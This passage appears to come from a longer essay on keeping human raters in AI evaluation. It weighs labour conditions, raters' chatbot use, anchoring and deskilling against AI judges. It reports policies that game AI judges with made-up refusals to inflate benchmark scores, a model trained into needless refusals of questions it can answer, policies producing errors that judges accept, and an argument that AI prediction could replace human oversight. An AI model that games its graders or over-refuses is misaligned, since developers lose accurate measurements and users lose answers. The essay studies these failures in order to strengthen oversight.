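The people who do this work often can't rely on it continuing. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a former content marketer called Katya in the article, enjoyed a well-paid project writing questions, ideal answers and criteria. Managers paused it two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. A later project was almost identical but paid $8 an hour less, and she also had to write requests that made the model fail, with no extra time. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed described the same pattern of rising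 demands, shorter time limits and falling pay.

Rating projects can end the same way. In late 2025, Business Insider reported on a Mercor project for Meta in which contractors compared and ranked models' responses. One contractor recalled managers stressing, shortly before Mercor scrapped the project, that the client was happy and had extended it until the end of the year. Mercor states in its advertisement for generalists that projects may be shortened or end early.

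Interruptions can also start with the customer. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security incident in March 2026, as Wired reported, and had not resumed it by late July.

Each time a labeling project is cancelled, the developer loses people who had learned its guidelines. Many checks for drift require comparable raters months apart. A developer who buys labels through a series of short projects may find that nobody from the first is available to relabel its items. In an excerpt published by Longreads, Dzieza predicts that the number of people doing data work may keep rising while each job lasts only until a model can imitate it.

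### Human labels written with AI

A rater under time pressure can ask a chatbot for the answer. One retail expert told Dzieza that the time limit per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the software that tracked her work and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so that neither could answer it. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded machine-written. Data companies forbid this because they sell verified human expertise, and they defend the tracking software as a way to prevent it. Huang and Wang also mention reports of experts who lend their names to synthetic data.

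Nobody knows how common the practice is among professional raters. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had, which may mean that newer researchers miss some cases. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted using them to answer open-ended questions.

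These figures are for written answers, and ratings may be better or worse. People have less reason to cheat on a short comparison, since clicking a score takes little effort. But cheating on a rating is much harder to detect, because the researchers who noticed AI use relied mainly on a telltale writing style, which a score lacks, and on unusually fast completion.

Using several raters per output protects less than it appears to. If two of the three raters ask the same chatbot, its answer becomes the majority label. If each rater has a one-in-three chance of doing so, this would happen on about 26% of outputs. If the chatbot and the AI judge also shared a model, the audit would partly compare that model with itself.

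### Raters who see the AI's verdict first

Developers sometimes create the same problem themselves by showing raters a suggested label, hoping to save time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this in a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. The workers read excerpts from community discussions, including 200 about health and vaccination in New York, and chose which themes applied to each. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw labels from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, either listed below the text or already highlighted in the form.

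The suggestions didn't save time. Workers on the New York excerpts averaged 54 seconds per item without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident, and they adopted so many of them that the distribution of labels changed significantly. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as the correct answers, the models scored significantly better than against independent labels. Careless clicking doesn't seem to explain this, because workers failed the comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without.

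Suppose an AI judge disagrees with independent raters on 20% of outputs. If raters see the judge's verdict first and adopt it in half of those cases, an audit based on their labels will find only 10% disagreement. Choosing outputs at random or using inverse-propensity weighting doesn't fix this, because both correct for which outputs people labelled, not for what influenced the labels.

People don't follow every cue. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) had people rate answers that were identical except for an added marker, such as an appeal to popular opinion or to an authority. For all four kinds of marker, the human ratings stayed within 0.30 points on every dimension of quality, while the AI judge's scores fell by between 0.57 and 1.56 points. The results may differ from Schroeder and colleagues' because their workers were given a ready-made label for a task with several defensible answers,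 whereas a marker leaves the rater to work out a score. A developer can keep the judge's label from influencing a rater's by recording the rater's label before revealing the judge's.

### Raters under strain

Raters who are exhausted, rushed or badly trained can produce poor labels even when they judge independently. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Among those given an estimated time per task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Only 23% had health insurance through their employer, and the study found little or no access to mental health benefits among people whose work includes reviewing harmful content.

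Dzieza's interviews describe the effects on individuals. Katya accepted one project at 45 minutes' notice on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep. Mimi, a television writer, said the work had a terrible psychological effect. Another writer, Chris, feared losing his place on a project and turned off the timer while he read instructions or whenever he exceeded the limit. If many raters do this, the developer's records will understate how long careful work takes, and managers may then set the next time limit too low.

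This is good evidence of bad working conditions, but neither source compared labels from tired and rested raters, so the loss of accuracy is unknown.

Even well-rested people miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People auditing a good system also see mostly acceptable outputs. Reading text is a different task from searching images, but if raters also missed 30% of bad answers, a true failure rate of 1% would appear as 0.7%. A developer can counter this by mixing in known bad answers and excluding them when estimating the failure rate.

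### Whether people lose the skill

Christiano worried that people who are never consulted might forget how to judge. The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine, in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

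The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the decline. The computer scientist Venet Osmani pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose over the same period from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, and that the heavier workload could have tired the doctors. The two periods also involved different patients, although the researchers adjusted for age and sex. And three months is a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill.

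These doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI in the later period, so they weren't out of practice either. If AI did cause the decline, it's more likely because they came to rely on the highlighting and searched less carefully without it. The closest parallel in AI oversight is a rater who usually sees an AI judge's verdict and occasionally has to work without one.

Airline pilots are a better comparison for people who simply practise less. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Even pilots who seldom practised had mostly kept their ability to control the aircraft and scan the instruments. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument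 had failed. Judging an AI system's output is more like those mental tasks than like handling the controls. But the study was small and tested each pilot at only one point in time, so it can't show how quickly the ability fades.

A developer can measure its raters' accuracy by including outputs whose correct labels are already known. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, it needs raters to provide about 200 labels on these outputs before the fall and 200 after. In the budget above, each rater judges 60 outputs a week. If a tenth of those have known labels, one rater takes about 33 weeks to provide 200 labels, but the pool of 15 takes just over two weeks, fast enough to catch a decline that the raters share. At 30 outputs a week, the whole pool would need about 22 weeks.

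## Whether AI judges can do without fresh human labels

If AI judges could work without new human labels, a developer would not need to keep raters. This would save money, and AI judges may also avoid some of the weaknesses of human labels.

### The case for substitution

People often disagree about which answer is better. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that human raters agreed on 73% to 77% of comparisons in a well-known set of summaries. An AI judge that agreed with raters equally often would predict a rater's choice about as well as another rater would.

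Strong judges are also more accurate on unfamiliar answers. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, discuss RM-Bench, which tests whether a predictor can judge answers without being swayed by their style. On its hardest comparisons, a leading reward model was right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model not specially trained as a judge, was right 78.9% of the time.

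Written principles are quicker to change than a dataset. Suppose people have compared 20,000 pairs of answers for a company, and its lawyers then forbid answers that promise delivery dates. Relabelling the pairs at five minutes each would take about 1,670 hours. A developer can add the rule to an AI judge's instructions in minutes and have the judge compare all 20,000 pairs again for less than $200.

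An AI judge that works from instructions has no fitted reward model that can become outdated. But its standards for a good answer still come from earlier training, so its judgments can fail to reflect later changes in people's tastes. Its supplier can also update it without notice.

The speed of written principles helps only if people can write down what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) tested whether AI systems predicted people's choices better from instructions those people had written or by learning from the choices themselves. The instructions worked less well, mainly because people struggled to put their preferences into words. When an AI wrote the instructions instead, predictions matched 73% of choices, about the same as when systems learned from choices. The AI's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. Text can therefore express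 these preferences, but people leave a lot out, and judging real outputs is one way to find what is missing.

### AI and human feedback compared in 2023

In a study first released in 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google used pairs of answers that people had already compared, covering summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They trained one reward model on the original human choices and another on the choices that a large language model, PaLM 2 L, made on the same pairs. They then trained a policy much smaller than PaLM 2 L against each reward model and asked people to rank the results.

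| Result of the human rankings | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback beat the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback beat the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback beat human feedback | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human feedback in this table was statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, people rated as harmless 88% of replies from the model trained with AI feedback, 76% from the model trained with human feedback and 64% from the starting model.

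The researchers also tried direct scoring, which uses no reward model. The judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives a 20% probability to a 6, 50% to a 7 and 30% to an 8, the average is 7.1, which the method rescales to lie between −1 and 1.

When a policy was trained directly on a small model's scores, people preferred its summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time. They did so 68% of the time when the small model's labels were first used to train a reward model, which then scored the policy. In helpful dialogue, the directly scored policy beat the starting model 66% of the time, even though the judge and the starting policy were the same model. Lee, Phatale and colleagues suggest that direct scoring did better because it avoided both a stale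 reward model and the information lost in fitting one, but the two effects can't be separated in this experiment.

People judged the final policies, so this is better evidence than many later studies that rely on AI graders. But both reward models learned from a fixed dataset of old answers. The comparison shows that an AI could replace the people who labelled that dataset, but it doesn't test AI feedback against fresh human labels on what the policy wrote during training. On summaries, the judge agreed with people at most 78% of the time, while people agreed with each other 73% to 77% of the time. The 78% figure makes the judge look better relative to people than it was, because the researchers measured it only on comparisons where the human rater had been highly confident.

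In 2023, adding AI labels to human ones brought no improvement over human labels alone. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) got better results by using human labels to correct the AI's bias than by mixing the two. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* gave judges a good answer to compare responses against. Models that trained themselves with these judges performed about as well as models trained with fitted reward models. Weaker judges improved with answers from leading AI models, while stronger judges could still improve with answers written by people.

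For some factual questions, a developer may need neither labels nor a judge. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short questions or say "I don't know". They rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its own samples had given before training, and for abstaining where the samples disagreed. On new questions, these models scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of models trained with the correct answers. Even training with graders that knew the answers corrected only about one in a hundred answers to new questions. The method needs short answers that a program can count, so it would not work for longer writing such as a letter of condolence.

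### The committee that need not meet

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in December 2024 that AI should support human raters without fully replacing them. They proposed giving raters an AI assistant that points out flaws, and combining separate human and AI ratings based on which is likely to be more reliable in each case. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues studied this approach in fact-checking, using the AI rater's confidence to decide how to combine the ratings.

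A commenter called Charlie objected that people are inconsistent even in neutral settings and change their conclusions when someone frames a question differently. Charlie wanted AI to learn an account of human values that allows for this inconsistency. Charlie also argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so a capable AI could predict its verdict and use the prediction as feedback. Charlie concluded that "if the prediction is accurate, then actual humans meeting in committee is unnecessary."

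Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know that an AI's predictions of human judgments were accurate. They agreed that people could do less once an evaluation had shown that the predictions were accurate, but expected some checks to continue because values change and systems drift. They also argued that people are the source of information about human values, even if their quick answers are unreliable. A better process might be for people to deliberate, an AI to draft a set of principles from their answers, and people to then criticise the draft.

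Charlie's conclusion follows from the premise, but the developer can't check the premise without the committee's verdicts. Suppose the committee meets on 300 randomly chosen proposals and the AI predicts every verdict correctly. The developer can then be 95% confident that the AI's error rate on similar proposals was below about 1% at that time. If the committee never meets again, the developer can't tell whether later predictions are still accurate. Christiano's coin flip avoids this by having people keep judging a few cases chosen at random. Charlie's argument is therefore a good reason for the committee to meet less often, but not to stop meeting.

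Charlie also argued that an AI could manipulate real people more easily than it could manipulate a prediction inside its own decision process. Bridgers and colleagues replied that an AI able to predict people perfectly might also deceive them, or behave differently once deployed. Having people review a random sample of past decisions reduces the risk of manipulation, because they see each decision too late to approve it. But a persuasive proposal could still mislead the reviewers.

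In one recent test, a language model still predicted individual people's choices poorly. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gave the model some of a buyer's choices between pairs of descriptions and had it predict the rest. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Policies trained against reasoning judges

A strong judge can also become less reliable when a policy trains against it. Liu and colleagues found this when they compared judges that reason at length with judges that score directly. They used a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, to label about 164,000 examples, then trained smaller judges on those labels. The reasoning judges also learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning.

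Larger direct scorers only delayed the over-optimisation described earlier. According to the reference judge, policies trained against the reasoning judges kept improving, slowly at first and then rapidly after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

One of these policies, built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different AI grader, GPT-4.1. It used the made-up refusals described earlier to score 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5's 85.2% and behind only OpenAI's o3. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs and found the same strategy in all of them, so a person could have discovered the problem by reading one or two.

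The experiment also shows a limit to revising written principles. The researchers had put rules against such tricks in the judge's instructions from the start. They then rewrote the instructions several times to target this particular trick, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. Rubrics written by the reference judge slightly raised a direct scorer's agreement with that judge, but the policies trained against the scorer still over-optimised.

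### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Running a strong judge on every answer is slow, so Xu, Lu and colleagues used one only where a cheaper reward model was unsure. Their reward model learned from 6,766 human comparisons. For each new pair of answers, it computes a score difference and a number u, which is near 1 for familiar pairs and rises as pairs become less like the training data. The predicted difference is

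score difference ÷ u

If the first answer scores 2 points higher than the second, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 88% when u is 1 and 81% when u is 1.4. When u exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 decides the comparison instead.

| Share of comparisons sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy on RM-Bench, chosen by uncertainty | Accuracy on RM-Bench, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
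| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The gains in policy training were much smaller. Sending 18.3% of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 raised the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard from 28.1% to 29.8%, compared with 28.5% when a similar number were chosen at random. AI graders supplied these win rates, so it's unclear whether people would notice the difference.

Routing reduces staleness by using a stronger judge on unfamiliar answers. It doesn't help when the reward model is confident but wrong about a pair, or when both models make the same mistake. Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest also sending the most uncertain cases to people, which would add human labels on the policy's new answers.

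### Forty million pairs guided by human labels

Human labels can also improve the labels that AI systems produce. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million pairs of answers from public sources and used 26 million of them to train reward models. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, people labelled some pairs and AI judges labelled others after seeing similar pairs that people had already labelled. The researchers found where the current reward model disagreed with people, collected more pairs like those, and repeated the process eight times. The second stage used no new human labels.

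The resulting model with 8 billion parameters beat every other open reward model on seven benchmarks. The researchers tested parts of the process separately during the first round. Filtering the data with AI judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the AI judges similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to what they achieved alone.

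The labelling method also mattered. Human labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points when raters saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when raters also had search engines, AI tools and written guidelines for each case. The raters could consult an AI but had to make the final judgment themselves.

These results support using a small set of careful human labels to guide a much larger number of AI labels. But the answers came from existing datasets, not from a policy being trained against the reward model. If a policy starts producing a new kind of answer, the AI judges will have no similar human-labelled examples to use.

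### How a shared error survives

When related models train, grade and evaluate a policy, an error they share can look like an improvement. Yue and Vance's experiments show how this can start. The model earned 1 point for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for saying "I don't know". Yue and Vance made one judge so strict that it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, that the model answered correctly. The judge rejected eleven of those answers.

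After training, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of the capitals of former states that it could name before, even though the test questions never appeared in training. The training had not erased this information, since the model gave the right capital for 94% of the ones it had refused when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

Suppose the same judge also evaluates the result. A correct answer that the judge rejects scores 0 and a refusal scores 0.5, so the model's measured score rises by half a point when it stops answering. Its true score falls by half a point, because the correct answer was worth 1. You can't see the problem in the overall accuracy and refusal rate either, because the model refuses more often on these questions and less often on others.

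Changing only the twelve verdicts by hand could move the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. A few human labels could therefore have prevented the failure, but only if they covered the right questions. If people had checked a random 100 of the 750 training answers, they would have seen between one and two of the twelve on average, and none about 18% of the time.

Using judges from several companies didn't solve the problem. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges led Yue and Vance's two trained models to refuse 85% and 95% of these capitals.

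A policy can also learn to produce errors that several judges accept. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small Qwen model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems, and kept its accuracy low by preventing it from reasoning before it answered. The model went from approving 72% of its answers to approving 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. A panel of three judges from different model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though it passed an answer only if all three agreed.

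When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2%, even though it could still see the policy's answer. Telling it to recompute the answer before judging had not worked. Yue and Vance's voting method has a similar advantage, because the answer under review can't influence the model's earlier samples. Both methods require an answer that a grader can work out independently.

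The possible damage also depends on how often the policy is wrong. The gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy can be at most

1 − accuracy

When accuracy was 20%, the judge could overstate performance by up to 80 percentage points. When Zhou let the model reason, accuracy was about 84%, so the judge could overstate performance by at most 16 points. The observed gap was about 9 points.

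### Whether judges favour their own answers

A judge may also prefer answers from its own model family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge one another's answers in 9,312 trials. On average, a family's answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other judges, although no model judged its own answers. This difference is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark. The preference remained after the researchers accounted for human judgments of quality, which were available for a small subset.

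Hiding which model wrote each answer may do little to stop AI judges from favoring their own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every AI judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the models' identities reduced this bias by only about 8%. Awuni and colleagues found that judges tended to favor text they could predict more easily, which may partly explain the bias. Rubrics don't remove it either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), one small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points on a set of health questions, while Llama models showed no strong preference for their own answers. The bias was lower on criteria that are easier to verify.

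Other evidence suggests that many studies exaggerate self-preference. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took cases where a judge's own answer was wrong or worse than its rival, swapped in a similarly poor answer from another model, and checked whether the judge still voted for the replacement. On one set of chat prompts, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own worse answers 37.6% of the vote, only 4.9 points more than it gave other models' worse answers. Across four earlier experiments, the judges' uncertainty explained 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, also found no strong tendency for leading models to favour their own families.

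Self-preference therefore seems real in some models but smaller than early studies reported. This is only partly reassuring for oversight, because a judge that approves a wrong answer does as much damage when it can't solve the problem as when it favours its own output. A judge from another model family may be equally unable to solve the problem.

Training on AI labels creates further links between policy and judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes judges that give inflated scores to models trained on data from a model related to the judge. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that hidden traits can pass from a judge to a policy through scores alone. The effect was clear when the judge and policy were the same model, but indistinguishable from zero when the judge came from another family.

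Evaluating a policy with a judge from a different model family is a sensible precaution against favouritism and inherited traits. It protects less against ignorance that the two families share, and that protection may be shrinking, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

### Which tasks need few fresh labels

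Tasks with short answers that a grader can work out independently need few fresh labels. These include arithmetic, many factual questions and requirements such as "exactly five artefacts". People should still check a small random sample, plus extra cases from each kind of question, because a judge can be wrong about a whole category while its average looks normal. A developer can also rely more on an AI judge when it makes far fewer mistakes than the model it grades, as when a leading model grades a small one.

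Writing, advice and conversation need regular human labels because these tasks often have no independent answer to check against, people's standards change, and a policy can learn tricks that stronger judges miss. Reading a few dozen outputs can reveal a trick that the policy uses constantly, but not a gradual decline or a rare danger.

Although their results for AI feedback were favourable, Lee, Phatale and colleagues recommend treating the judgments of trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment, where the stakes are high.

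Many tasks include some work that can be checked without people and some that needs human judgment. For the museum prompt, a program can count the artefacts, and an AI judge with access to reliable sources can check their dates and cultures. People need to judge whether the descriptions would make a visitor curious, so a developer with few human labels should use most of them for that.
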